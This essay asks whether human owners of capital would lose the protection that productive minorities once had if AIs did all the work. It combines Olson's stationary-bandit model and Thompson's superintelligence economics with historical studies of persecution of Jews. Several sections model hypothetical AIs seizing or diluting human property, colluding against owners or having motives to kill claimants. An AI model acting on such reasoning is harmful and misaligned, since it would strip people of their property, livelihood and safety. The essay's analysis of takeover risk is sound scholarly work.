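# Would human owners of capital lose the protection that productive minorities had?

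## What does the argument claim?

Weak minorities have often lived among people who could have robbed, expelled or killed them but did not. One explanation is that the minorities were useful. Their members lent money, traded over long distances, practised crafts that few others knew or paid heavy taxes, and a ruler who destroyed them lost their future services and taxes. A productive minority is a weak group that is useful to its stronger neighbours in this way, and protection by usefulness is the safety it gains as a result.

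Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask what would happen if humans became a weak group with nothing to supply. They imagine a future in which AI systems and robots do all the work, and people live on income from the shares, land and buildings they own. A king who drives out his bankers loses their services, but AIs that took a person's shares in a power station would still have a working power station. If that is right, the protection that productive minorities had would not extend to human owners of capital.

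In the phrase "human owners of capital", capital means everything productive other than labour. It is distinct from "human capital", the economists' term for skill and schooling. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses "human capital" in that sense. Once a machine operates better and more cheaply than a surgeon, her training, which is human capital, loses its market value, while her shares in a hospital company, which are capital, may gain value. The argument is about her shares. If she lives on them and no longer works or manages anything, she is a rentier, someone whose income comes from owning assets. Below, "idle human owners" means rentiers who do no work that the AI economy needs, and "idle" is not meant as a criticism.

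### An economy without human work

The podcast *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026) gives the clearest picture of this economy. Filan asked Assadi to imagine a year such as 2100, when AIs do practically all the work. Before that, AIs and people worked side by side for some decades, because the early AIs were better than humans at some things and worse at others, and during that time the AIs became part of the human property system. They now produce valuable goods in great quantity and are happy to sell them to people, who pay with what their land and companies earn. Assadi accepted this picture. In his version, people do not own the AIs, which earn wages and hold property, but they may own nearly anything else, including the firms that make AIs.

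Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that workers and equipment have so far needed each other. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulate equipment, the return on it falls and wages rise. Owners of capital in developed countries have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of national income. Trammell and Patel argue that once robots can do the workers' jobs, extra equipment can be used without extra workers, and the owners' share rises towards 100 per cent.

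Trammell and Patel call this state full automation. They define it loosely, as a state in which machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People might still work under that definition, even for high wages. The argument about protection needs a stricter condition, that AIs and robots do all work at lower cost than people can. Otherwise the owners could take jobs, and somebody would lose something if they were gone. The blog post *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, quotes Paul Crowley on this point. He sees no reason why anyone would employ him if models do everything he does, better and faster, for less than it costs him to eat.

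Growiec and colleagues put the difference into a formula. In their model, output depends on physical capital and on a thinking input, S, which combines human thinking, H, with the quantity of AI, A:

S = (β·H^ω + (1 − β)·A^ω)^(1/ω)

The number β, between 0 and 1, weighs the two ingredients, and ω measures how easily one replaces the other. If ω is below zero, S falls to zero as H falls to zero, however much AI there is, so production stops without people. If ω is above zero, setting H to zero leaves (1 − β)^(1/ω)·A, which is positive, so production continues without people. The formula does not include ownership, so the same machines produce the same output whoever owns them.

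After full automation, the one thing owners would still contribute is saving. They would choose how much of their return to spend and how much to reinvest, and Trammell and Patel think this choice would matter more for growth than it does today. But this would make owners only slightly useful, since whoever seized the capital could reinvest the returns just as well.

Few people would enter this economy as comfortable owners. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households held 54 per cent of the public shares owned by Americans in 2023, and the poorer half held 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth. People like these would depend on the state or on charity. The argument still matters to them, because a state can support them by taxing human-owned capital only while humans own some.

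In an earlier essay, the blogger L Rudolf L drew a political conclusion from the same economics. Astral Codex Ten's post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the essay. AI takes over all labour, including founding companies. Everyone gets about equally good investment advice from AIs, so fortunes grow at the same rate and the ranking of rich and poor stays fixed. Governments also lose one of their reasons to treat citizens well, because a strong country needs an educated and fairly free workforce today but may not in the future. L Rudolf L was writing about states and their citizens, but most of the argument about protection is the same, with AIs in place of the state and property owners in place of the citizens.

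### The hope that trade would be cheaper than conquest

Some people think law and markets could keep humans safe even among stronger AIs. An AI that can earn, buy, sign contracts and go to court has a peaceful way of getting what it wants, and fighting would use up resources. For example, in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib argues that giving AIs the right to contract, hold property and sue would lower the risk that they try to attack humanity and take over.

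Versions of the argument differ on what AIs would get from humans in return. As Assadi explained to Filan, Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein assume that AIs still want to hire people, for instance to maintain data centres. Humans would then be a productive minority, and the usual protection would cover them. Assadi instead assumes that AIs need no human labour, and argues that they would leave human property alone because taking it might disrupt the capital markets on which their own wealth depends.

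Filan doubted that this would be enough. He replied that property rights are valuable because they let agents who do useful things coordinate and invest. If humans do nothing useful, their property rights are worth little to anyone else, and AIs could distinguish between those who contribute something, however modest, and those who contribute nothing. His objection is nearly the same as the argument from productive minorities, except that it doesn't include the history.

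### The argument in four steps

1. Strong groups have often spared weak minorities because harming them was costly.
2. The cost was the loss of what the minority would have gone on producing.
3. Idle human owners in a fully automated economy produce nothing, so nobody loses any output by robbing them.
4. Therefore this reason for sparing weak groups does not apply to idle human owners.

The reasoning is valid as far as it goes, and most of the doubt is about the historical claim that rulers spared useful people because they were useful. The economist Mancur Olson built a well-known model of the ruler's side of that calculation, but it is harder to show from what rulers did that this was their reason. The claim that idle owners produce nothing is nearly true by definition if one assumes full automation, so a critic has to dispute that assumption or find some service that owners provide without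 working.

The word "the" in the second step also implies that usefulness was the only reason strong groups held back, but they may have had several. Filan and Assadi discussed the damage from the fight itself and the fear of being next. If reasons like these mattered most in the past, the end of usefulness would change less than the argument suggests.

The closest published argument to this one is *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, which differs in that the state takes the owners' property. It describes a pyramid with AIs and robots at the base, the state at the top, and a thin layer of human shareholders in between who have no function. When war comes, the state requisitions planes and factories. The owners sue, and the state arrests them and changes some entries in a database. The next morning, the AI that runs a missile company has a new board of generals and members of Congress,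 and it goes back to building missiles. The post also answers the objection that countries which respect property do better than countries which plunder. It argues that they do better because people work badly when they expect to lose what they produce, and that obedient AIs would not react this way.

Trammell and Patel apply the same premise to a much milder case, a democracy taxing its billionaires. They expect redistribution to become easier after full automation, mainly because a government would no longer have to let people keep most of what they earn to get them to work hard. But the democracy and the wartime state both calculate what they would lose by taking wealth, and a population of AIs would make the same calculation.

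*Dos Capital* predicts that if humans did not lose their wealth fast enough by other means, the AIs themselves would at some point coordinate to take human property while respecting each other's. It claims this has commonly happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power, but names none. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with the first step above, since wealthy and powerless people who lost everything may well have been useful at the time.

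### What does not follow

A group that loses one protection may still have others, and even a group with none is in danger only if someone would gain by attacking it. Anyone thinking of robbing a weaker party has to weigh what they could take against the lost output, the fight, and the alarm the robbery would spread among everyone else who owns things. Full automation eliminates the lost output, but not the fight or the alarm. Assadi's whole case rests on the alarm. He thinks AIs that expect to become obsolete one day have the same interest in protecting idle owners as workers have in protecting pensioners.

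The size of human owners' share of capital also matters, and it may shrink without anyone seizing their property. According to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), people could lose their place in the economy lawfully, as new kinds of capital appear, newcomers own much of them, and the old owners' fraction falls with each round of growth. The essay estimates that incumbents probably get less than half of new value. If they got exactly half, and each round dwarfed everything before it, the original owners would hold less than 1 per cent after seven rounds, though they might all be far richer than they are now. Jan Kulveit, commenting under Trammell and Patel's essay, thinks it more likely that the human share of capital will drift towards zero than that the heirs of today's rich will inherit the galaxies.

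Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent and without full payment, so it differs from this kind of dilution. It also differs from extermination, because a state or a society of AIs could void all human property titles and still feed and house everyone, at very little cost if the economy were rich enough. Astral Codex Ten considers a benign case, in which AIs with good values even out human wealth for the general good. Expropriation comes in degrees. *Dos Capital* treats an aggressive wealth tax as the "nice" case of disregarding private property. That is consistent with the definition above, though few people would class a tax with confiscation.

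Expropriation would still be harmful. Unlike workers whose savings are stolen, idle owners have no wages to fall back on, so once their property is gone they would depend on whatever the new owners choose to give them. People could also die without being attacked if AIs outbid them for energy and other necessities, a possibility that *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* leaves open.

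### Three assumptions

The scenario assumes full automation, which can be disputed. Growiec and colleagues, writing in September 2026, call it plausible and say that it has not happened yet. Trammell and Patel cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 25 per cent chance that machines could do all human work by 2058 and put the median date just after 2100. AI has advanced quickly since then, so those dates deserve little weight. But if people keep even a few tasks that AIs cannot do more cheaply, they also keep some of the protection that comes from being useful.

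A second assumption is that AIs would win a fight with humans. Assadi told Filan that much weaker groups, such as insurgents, have often inflicted heavy losses on the winning side. Filan added that the more valuable the AIs' possessions are, the more humans could destroy, unless the AIs are also far better at security. Trammell and Patel think that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and they hope to keep some of that power in many hands. Kulveit's objection is hard to answer. He points out that engineered viruses, for example, kill people but do not harm a state that runs on machines. He adds that if the threat did work, large free populations would become a danger that any state would want to reduce. This form of leverage could therefore leave humans less safe overall.

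The remaining assumption is that AIs have aims of their own and can act on them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* recommends keeping this assumption false by preventing any population of AIs that can copy itself, trade and support itself financially. A commenter on *on owning galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sees a strong possibility that AIs will continue to follow a written specification in the spirit their makers intended, as they do now. Human owners would then have nothing to fear from the AIs' own ambitions, but they would still have to fear whoever gives the AIs orders. If a government seized the factories, the AIs would work for it as readily as they had for the shareholders.

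## Why would a stronger party spare a weaker one that is useful?

The standard account of rulers sparing people for their future output is the theory of dictatorship in Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Warlords like Feng conquered a territory, taxed its people heavily and pocketed much of the money. Feng also used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them year after year and the bandits soon moved on.

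Olson argues that people who expect a roving bandit to plunder them have little reason to produce anything he might steal, so there is soon little to steal. A "stationary bandit" holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. If he takes a regular part of what people earn and lets them keep the rest, they go on working and saving, and over the years he collects more than he could by plunder. He also gains by forbidding murder and maiming, because every subject is a source of taxes. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle rather than to a wolf.

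Olson calls the rancher's stake in the herd an encompassing interest. A ruler who collects a third of any increase in national income gains by paying for a road or a court as long as the last dollar he spends adds at least three dollars to that income. The same stake limits his taxes. Above a certain rate, people produce so much less that his revenue falls, so he stops there out of self-interest. Olson thinks the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain took all they could get, which fits his theory.

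McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the theory into a formal model, which Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate. The ruler chooses a tax rate t and an amount G to spend on public goods such as roads and courts. Output, Y, rises with G and falls as t rises. He wants to make t·Y − G as large as possible, and at his best choice two conditions hold:

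Y + t·Y_t = 0

t·Y_G = 1

Y_G is the output that one more unit of public goods adds, so it must equal three when the tax rate is one third, as in Olson's example. Y_t is the change in output when the tax rate rises slightly, and it is negative. When the ruler raises the rate, he collects more from the output that remains but loses the tax on whatever people stop producing. He limits the rate only because Y_t is negative. If output did not fall when he raised taxes, the first condition could never hold, and he would keep raising the rate until he took everything.

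McGuire and Olson also prove that a ruling group earning a large enough share of market income will take nothing from the powerless, because the taxes would reduce its own earnings too much. This result might not protect human owners from AIs that earned nearly all the income in an economy. In Azfar and McGuire's version, one tax rate applies to all income, including the rulers' own. If AIs could tax idle human owners separately, the tax would not reduce what other AIs earn, unless it frightened them.

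Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) doubts that stationary bandits are so much better than roving ones, because much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. This is a good objection to the theory as a description of dictators, but it is weaker against the claim that a ruler who kills productive people loses their output. Stalin lost that output whether or not he cared about it. An AI that weighed such losses carefully might fit the theory better than most dictators have.

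### A superintelligence that wants zinc

Olson saw that the protection depends on how far ahead the ruler looks. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes it will yield that year. Subjects therefore have a reason to want their king to live long.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, University of Mississippi economist Thompson (2026) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He assumes the AI wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. In his running example, it makes paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own and produce. He then weakens the humans step by step to see when the AI would rob them.

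In the first case, a human government can still punish theft. The AI would gain most by stealing the humans' zinc without being punished, less by buying it, and least by stealing it and being punished, so it buys if it believes the threat. It will believe the threat only if punishing it would harm the humans less than the theft does. In the second case, no government is strong enough to punish theft, but several AIs each control a territory. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory and never return. The local AI may therefore prefer to take a little every year.

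Then Thompson removes the rivals, leaving one AI and nowhere to go. It can still choose between taxing the humans every year and seizing everything at once. Let T be what it gets in a year of taxing, S what it gets in the year it seizes everything, and s what it gets in each later year, when people no longer bother to produce much. The AI's patience is a number d between 0 and 1, called a discount factor. An AI with d = 0.9 values 100 units next year as much as 90 units now. Taxing for ever is worth

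T + dT + d²T + … = T/(1 − d)

and seizing is worth

S + ds + d²s + … = S + ds/(1 − d).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − d and rearranging shows that taxing is at least as good as seizing when

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the yearly output that a seizure would destroy, discounted because the loss starts next year. The right side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of seizing.

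Suppose seizing gives the AI S = 100 at once and s = 10 in each later period, while taxing gives it T = 40 every period. With a discount factor of d = 0.9, taxing forever is worth 400 and seizing is worth 190, so the AI taxes. At d = 0.6, taxing is worth 100 and seizing is worth 115, so the AI seizes. The two options are worth the same at d = 2/3, and above that the AI does better by taxing.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to preserve future output. The humans can still protect themselves by producing just enough zinc for their own use. That leaves almost nothing to steal, so if the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance for zinc that does not yet exist. It will do so if the discounted value of the trade is at least what it would get by ignoring the humans. Thompson borrows this idea from a model of bandits and traders in precolonial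 west central Africa.

He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI cares little about the future. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, since software with backups has no natural lifespan. He also warns that giving AIs only short-term aims, as some safety researchers propose, could make a powerful AI behave like a roving bandit.

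### Owners who produce nothing

Thompson does not apply his inequality to people who own things but make nothing. It can be applied to them with one substitution. Suppose idle human owners hold a power station that AIs run. The station yields as much in the years after a seizure as in the year of the seizure, so s equals S. The left side is then zero for any d, while the right side is still 60, so no degree of patience protects the owners.

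Patience increases the gain from seizing the owners' assets instead of taxing them. At d = 0.9, taxing the owners is worth 400 and seizing their assets is worth 1,000. At d = 0.99, the figures are 4,000 and 10,000. The patience that makes Thompson's AI a mild ruler of zinc producers also makes it place a higher value on a permanent income from seized property.

The step fails if s is not really equal to S. In Thompson's model s is low because people who have lost everything stop working, and he allows that a seizure might also destroy equipment. He needs some reason for a superintelligence to want human zinc at all, and finds it in comparative advantage, the principle that even a party better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. His result therefore rests on humans producing something. Where they produce a little, a rearrangement of the inequality shows how little protection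 they get:

S − T ≤ d(S − s)

The left side is now what the humans keep each year, which can't exceed the discounted value of what would be lost without them. If human work accounts for 5 units out of 100, s is 95, and an AI with d = 0.9 will leave them at most 4.5. The humans might legally own all 100, but their usefulness would protect only the part that matches their contribution.

Some of Thompson's other protections suit idle owners better than others. Punishment can protect them whether or not they are useful. A court that could fine an AI for stealing zinc could also fine it for stealing shares, and people who would be destitute without their property have every reason to bear the cost of enforcing the fine. But they would also need the strength to enforce it, which Thompson assumes only in his first case.

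Exit is harder for owners of capital than it was for productive minorities, because owners cannot take a power station with them. Some capital does move, and Olson observes that it often leaves dictatorships for stable democracies, even though those democracies already have plenty of it and offer modest returns. Owners of money or computer chips might likewise send them to whichever AI treated owners best. But once the chips arrived, the new host would face the same choice about whether to seize them as the old one did, and only the hope of attracting more chips would restrain it. Trading on credit would not protect idle owners, because it works by withholding goods that have not yet been produced, and a power station already exists.

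Thompson considers an AI that is indifferent to what humans own, perhaps because it does not rely on human inputs. He thinks such an AI would have little reason to steal, so on this view idle owners might be safe because nobody needs them. He thinks the AI might still harm people in passing, for example by polluting, but they could pay it to stop.

An AI may need nothing from human workers and still want what humans own. An AI that can run every power station without human help would still have as much use for another one. It would be indifferent to human property only if it already had all the resources it wanted, which is hard to reconcile with Thompson's own assumption that AIs will be acquisitive because resources help with almost any goal. The payment has a similar weakness, because it must be something the AI wants, and if the AI could simply take it, humans would again need some other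 protection.

Being unproductive can protect people from slavery. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, since captives could not produce enough beyond their own food to justify guarding them. A survey of ethnographic accounts that he cites found almost no mention of slaves among the simplest societies and frequent mention among farming ones. Thompson accepts that an AI that valued human output might enslave humans and feed them well. Owners of capital who produce nothing would have less to fear from slavery, but they would have valuable property to lose, such as power stations, which captives not worth guarding usually did not.

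### Other costs of robbery

The calculation so far leaves out the fight. Suppose that seizing the property costs the AI a single amount F, in destroyed machines or in effort diverted from other work. The limit on what the weak can keep each year becomes

S − T ≤ d(S − s) + (1 − d)F.

For idle owners the first term on the right is zero, so only the damage they could do in a fight protects them. If F is 50, half of what the property yields in a year, an AI with d = 0.9 will leave the owners up to 5 units a year to avoid fighting, and one with d = 0.99 will leave them up to half a unit. The fight happens once and the income continues forever, so a more patient AI is less deterred by the same fight. To protect an income of 60 a year against the more patient AI, the owners would have to threaten damage worth 6,000.

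Assadi's point about the losses that insurgents can inflict applies mainly to losses that continue. Yearly sabotage would reduce s, the yearly income after the seizure, so even a patient AI would take it into account. A short war that ended in the insurgents' final defeat would deter an AI much less.

Taking human property might also make the AIs' own property less secure. This harm, the precedent cost, counts among the yearly losses if the insecurity lasts, as does the loss of any service that humans still supply. Either loss could restore the gap between S and s that full automation closes. It would have to be about as large as the income the owners hope to keep, so it could be small if they are content to keep a small part of their income.

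### How much there is to take

AIs would also have to weigh the cost of seizing human property against the gain, which depends on how much humans own. Imagine an economy that produces 10,000 units a year, where seizing all human property would have a one-time cost to AIs of 5,000 units. If humans own 1 per cent, the seizure brings in 100 units a year, which an AI with d = 0.9 values at 1,000 in total, less than the cost. If humans own 80 per cent, it brings in 8,000 a year, worth 80,000 in total, or 16 times the cost.

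On these figures, the dilution that *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* describes would make the old owners less important but safer from robbery. Robbing them would be most tempting early on, while they still owned nearly everything, provided that AIs were already strong enough. The example assumes that small owners could fight as well as large ones, which is doubtful if fighting means buying robots. A more patient AI would again have more reason to rob them. If d = 0.99, even the 1 per cent is worth 10,000 to the AI, twice the cost of taking it.

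Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2024 against the common hope that AIs would let humans keep a small share of resources simply because they would give up little by doing so. An AI that wants more resources has a use for the last 1 per cent as well as for the first. How little it gives up would matter to an AI with at least a slight wish to be kind, but that wish would need some other source.

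Thompson gives a more selfish reason for leaving the poor alone. Stealing takes energy, computing power and attention, which an AI can use better elsewhere if the victims have next to nothing. This argument is convincing for people who produce only enough to live on, but much less so for people who hold 1 per cent of an enormous economy, especially if AIs could rob them by changing some entries in a database, as *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* imagines the state doing.

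### When killing pays

A similar calculation applies to killing. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, model when groups in conflict would choose mass killing. They predict that it is most likely in countries with high income from natural resources, low labour productivity, a polarised population and institutions that limit how groups can share the resource income. Their statistical results for countries and ethnic groups support the model's predictions about oil, gas and diamonds, and about other factors.

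Olson's reasoning implies that killers lose more output where their victims' work is productive. But an oil field can yield as much with fewer people living around it, and each survivor can get a larger share of the income. Full automation would increase the danger in two ways, because human labour would add almost nothing to output and income from machines that need no workers would resemble income from oil.

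The comparison supports less than it may seem to, because Esteban and colleagues studied conflicts between groups of humans, where the winners may have had to fear the losers' return. AIs that could permanently cancel human property titles would gain nothing more by killing the former owners, except whatever it cost to feed them. The constraint on sharing is more worrying. If rulers have to share with a group while its members are alive, they have a motive to reduce its numbers. Similarly, if humans had a claim on AI wealth that AIs could not cancel or evade, ruthless AIs would have a reason to want the claimants dead. A claim that is easy to cancel would not create this motive, but it would hardly protect the property.

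### The intelligence curse

Writers on AI have applied Olson's logic more often to states and their citizens than to AIs and human owners. The best-known version is *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). It is named after the resource curse, the tendency of states that live on oil or minerals to serve their ordinary citizens less well than states with more varied economies do. Resource revenue makes these states less dependent on taxing people's work, so they have less reason to educate people or keep them healthy. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that governments and companies living on income from AI will likewise lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as L Rudolf L argued.

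McGuire and Olson's second condition gives the same result. Their autocrat pays for a public good only while the output it adds brings him at least as much in taxes as it costs. He pays for schools if schooling makes taxpayers more productive. After full automation, schooling would add nothing to output, so he would stop paying for it, though he would still maintain the electricity grid. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores the related danger that human-level AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. He treats this as an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks an age of abundance and unprecedented freedom is also possible.

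However, a government can neglect people more easily than it can rob them. If it no longer needs educated workers, it can let the schools decay without fighting anyone, and citizens who depended on them lose a service the government provided. Taking an owner's shares requires someone to act, and the owner may resist. The record of oil states is therefore better evidence that rulers stop investing in people they don't need than that they take what those people own. The comparison with oil also leaves out the danger that AIs, unlike oil fields, might want the income for themselves.

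A government that taxes an AI company needs the company's machines, but these would yield the same taxes under any other owner, so the taxes do not make a shareholder more useful to it than an ordinary citizen. Drago and Laine propose deliberately developing technology that keeps humans relevant to the economy. If this succeeded, it would restore some of the protection that came from being useful, because a state that robbed or neglected people would again lose output. A shareholder would benefit if she used the technology to do work that AIs could not do as cheaply, but she would be as replaceable as before if she went on living from her dividends.

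## Does the historical record show that useful minorities were safer?

Some rulers knew that a minority could be useful to them. In the eleventh century the bishop of Speyer, a town on the Rhine, expected that bringing in Jews would increase the town's glory a thousandfold. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019) quote him in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, a study of why some towns later persecuted their Jews and others did not. But a ruler who praises a minority may still rob it, so economists have compared places to test whether usefulness gave protection. If it did, violence should have been rarer where a minority supplied something its neighbours lacked, and more common once the neighbours could manage without the minority.

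Most of these studies are about European Jews, who lived in hundreds of towns. Many Jews lent money, partly because the Church restricted lending at interest by Christians.

### The plague years

Between 1347 and 1352 the Black Death killed about 40 per cent of Europe's population, and many people believed that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells. Jedwab and colleagues identified 124 towns where Jews lived in 1347 and for which they had a rough death rate. In 58 of them, people killed or expelled Jews during the plague years.

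The economists expected the deaths to have two opposite effects. The more people died, the more the survivors would blame the Jews. But the plague also wrecked trade and credit, which made people who could still supply them more valuable. The second effect depends on complementarity, which means that each group supplies something the other needs.

On average, Jews were safer in towns where a larger share of people died. In a straight-line fit to the 124 towns, the chance of persecution was 83 per cent in a town with no deaths and fell by 0.9 percentage points for each per cent of the population that died. On this estimate, a town that lost a fifth of its people had about a 65 per cent chance of persecuting its Jews, and one that lost three fifths had about a 29 per cent chance.

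Chance had a lot to do with which towns suffered most. The ships that brought the disease were bound for Genoa but stopped at Messina in Sicily, and the plague was deadliest in the towns it reached early, whatever their size or wealth. When Jedwab and colleagues used only the part of mortality predicted by a town's connections to Messina, the fall was steeper, at 1.6 points. When they predicted mortality from the month the plague arrived, the fall was 2.8 points. When they instead added all 27 control variables, it shrank to half a point and was only weakly significant, which is not surprising with 124 towns.

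The economists doubt that people who were dying, or nursing the dying, simply had no strength left for a massacre, because a mob needed only knives and pitchforks and the plague stayed in a town for about five months. The fall is also just as steep if they leave out the quarter of towns that lost at least half their people.

None of this yet shows that usefulness saved anyone, so Jedwab and colleagues tested whether the risk of persecution fell faster as mortality rose in towns where Jews had more to offer. They found that it did. Where Jews lent money, each additional percentage point of mortality reduced the risk by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 elsewhere. They conclude that, at a given level of mortality, persecution was less likely where Jews played an important economic role. For lending, their estimates support this only where mortality was extremely high, because the lending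 towns started from a much higher risk. The table compares four kinds of town with all the others. Its first two columns of figures are the economists' estimates, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Kind of town | Extra risk with no deaths (points) | Change per 1% of deaths (points) | Extra risk at 40% mortality (points) | Safer than other towns above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews lent money | +60 | −0.8 | +28 | 75% mortality |
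| Best tenth for access to markets | +45 | −1.0 | +5 | 45% mortality |
| Largest tenth by population | +43 | −1.3 | −9 | 33% mortality |
| Near a crossing of trade routes | +28 | −0.9 | −8 | 31% mortality |

The average town in the sample lost about 39 per cent of its people. At that level, towns where Jews lent money were much more likely to attack them than towns where they did not. The difference disappears at a loss of 75 per cent, which very few towns reached. Large towns and towns on trade routes fit the theory better, though the starting figures for those two groups are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Good roads also show only that a town traded, and its Jews may have done little of the trading.

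Some of the apparent extra risk in lending towns may come from uneven records. Jedwab and colleagues took most of their information about Jewish life from the *Encyclopaedia Judaica*, whose entries vary greatly in length. Longer entries are more likely to mention both a moneylender and a massacre. Jedwab and colleagues also warn that lending towns may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even so, their estimates are hard to read as showing that moneylenders were generally safer than other Jews.

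### Old debts and new loans

A moneylender's neighbours have a reason to keep him because he will make loans in the future. But the debts they already owe him also give them a reason to get rid of him, since they may never have to pay if they kill him or burn his records.

The plague years show traces of the second reason. Farmers often borrowed for seed and food in April and May and had to repay around October. In towns the plague first reached at either time of year, high mortality did not protect Jews. Jedwab and colleagues think debtors may have hoped to escape repayment, although Easter, when Christians traditionally blamed Jews for the death of Jesus, could explain the spring result. In an earlier draft of the study, *Economic Shocks, Inter-Ethnic Complementarities and the Persecution of Minorities*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2017) add that bishops and self-governing cities in the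 Holy Roman Empire took the opportunity to steal Jewish property and destroy debt records.

The clearest evidence that lending could be dangerous comes from the Russian Empire. *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) studies pogroms, or mob attacks on a minority, between 1800 and 1927. It divides the territory into grid cells and uses hot spring weather, which reduced the grain harvest, as a source of hardship that nobody had caused. Koyama's survey chapter, *Economic History*, gives the main results from the paper's 2016 draft. When a bad harvest coincided with political unrest, the probability of a pogrom rose by 3.8 percentage points. Under the same conditions, it was 7.3 points higher for each increase of one standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread between places, in the Jewish share of moneylenders.

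Crises were most likely to end in violence where Jews did most of the lending, which is also where their neighbours would have found them hardest to replace. This fits poorly with the idea that usefulness protects a minority. Grosfeld and her colleagues explain the pattern by what people expected of the future. In quiet times, a lender could let a farmer postpone his payment after a poor harvest, because both expected to go on doing business. During a revolution or a war, neither could count on that, so lenders demanded their money at once and debtors attacked them.

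If this explanation is right, a group that is hard to replace can still lose its protection as soon as people stop expecting to deal with it again. Olson saw the same weakness in a king who does not expect to live long. The explanation is less secure than the harvest result because the Jewish share of lenders, unlike the weather, did not vary by chance. Places with many Jewish lenders may have differed in other ways, such as how deeply their farmers were in debt.

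Idle human owners would be in a worse position than these moneylenders, who could at least offer their debtors another loan. A share or a bond is a claim on what others produce, much like an old debt, and everyone who pays it would gain if it disappeared.

### Bad harvests and weak rulers

Rulers in difficulty had reasons not to wait for a minority's future taxes. In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, Anderson, Johnson and Koyama (2017) collected 1,366 persecutions of Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800 and matched them with estimates of growing-season temperatures. In any five years, a city had about a 2 per cent chance of a persecution. If the previous five years had been colder by one standard deviation, roughly a third of a degree Celsius, the chance rose by between 1 and 1.5 percentage points. If the cold lasted fifty years, the risk over the whole period would rise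 from about 18 per cent to between 26 and 30 per cent.

Cold weather did not make Jewish merchants or lenders less useful. *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, 2013), a draft of the study, uses a simple model to show why a ruler might turn on them anyway. The ruler faces the same choice as Thompson's AI, except that if he seizes everything, he also expels the minority and gets nothing from it later. After a failed harvest, hungry peasants may rebel unless he gives them something. If a year's taxes from the minority are not enough to keep the peace, he may need to seize everything at once, even though he will be poorer later.

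The effect of cold was strongest in weak states and on poor soil, as the model predicts. But the comparison across cities cannot show whether weak rulers robbed the Jews because they could not risk waiting, or wanted to protect them and failed. Anderson and colleagues describe a case of failed protection. After several disastrous harvests, bands of peasants known as the Shepherds attacked Jews across southern France in 1320. The king defended the Jews where he could, and the massacres happened where his authority was weak.

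Expulsions come closer than massacres to testing the ruler's own decision, since they were usually more orderly. Another early draft, *From the Persecuting to the Protective State?* (Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, 2013), covers only expulsions, 785 of them. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, cold weather raised the risk of expulsion by one or two percentage points, from about 2.5 per cent in any five years. Anderson, Johnson and Koyama found no effect after 1600, and they think one reason is that states had become stronger. A government that could tax everyone depended less on one rich minority, but it also had less to fear from a mob.

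This complicates the argument about AIs. If the economists are right, Jews in western Europe became safer while governments needed their taxes less and less. That would mean strong institutions can protect a minority that is becoming less useful to the ruler, provided that whoever controls those institutions wants to protect it.

A ruler could prefer seizure to taxation without being unusually short-sighted. Philip IV of France, who reigned from 1285 to 1314, gave up a steady income when he expelled the Jews to take their property. Anderson and colleagues cite a calculation that this may have been the right choice, given his political and financial situation, if he discounted the future at the prevailing interest rate of 12 per cent. At that rate, seizing everything is worth more than taxing for ever if it raises more than about nine years' taxes. The Jews' usefulness determined how much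 he could tax them each year, so he gained more from seizure the larger their accumulated wealth was relative to that tax.

### Inviting them back

Some rulers and towns recognized a minority's value only after it had gone. Philip's successor let Jews return to France in 1315 on condition that they act as moneylenders and fiscal agents for the crown. Jews returned to Nuremberg soon after the massacre there during the plague, and towns often offered tax breaks to attract settlers after a pogrom. In Aragon, where the plague was severe, King Pedro barred creditors from suing Jews for a year so that their communities could recover.

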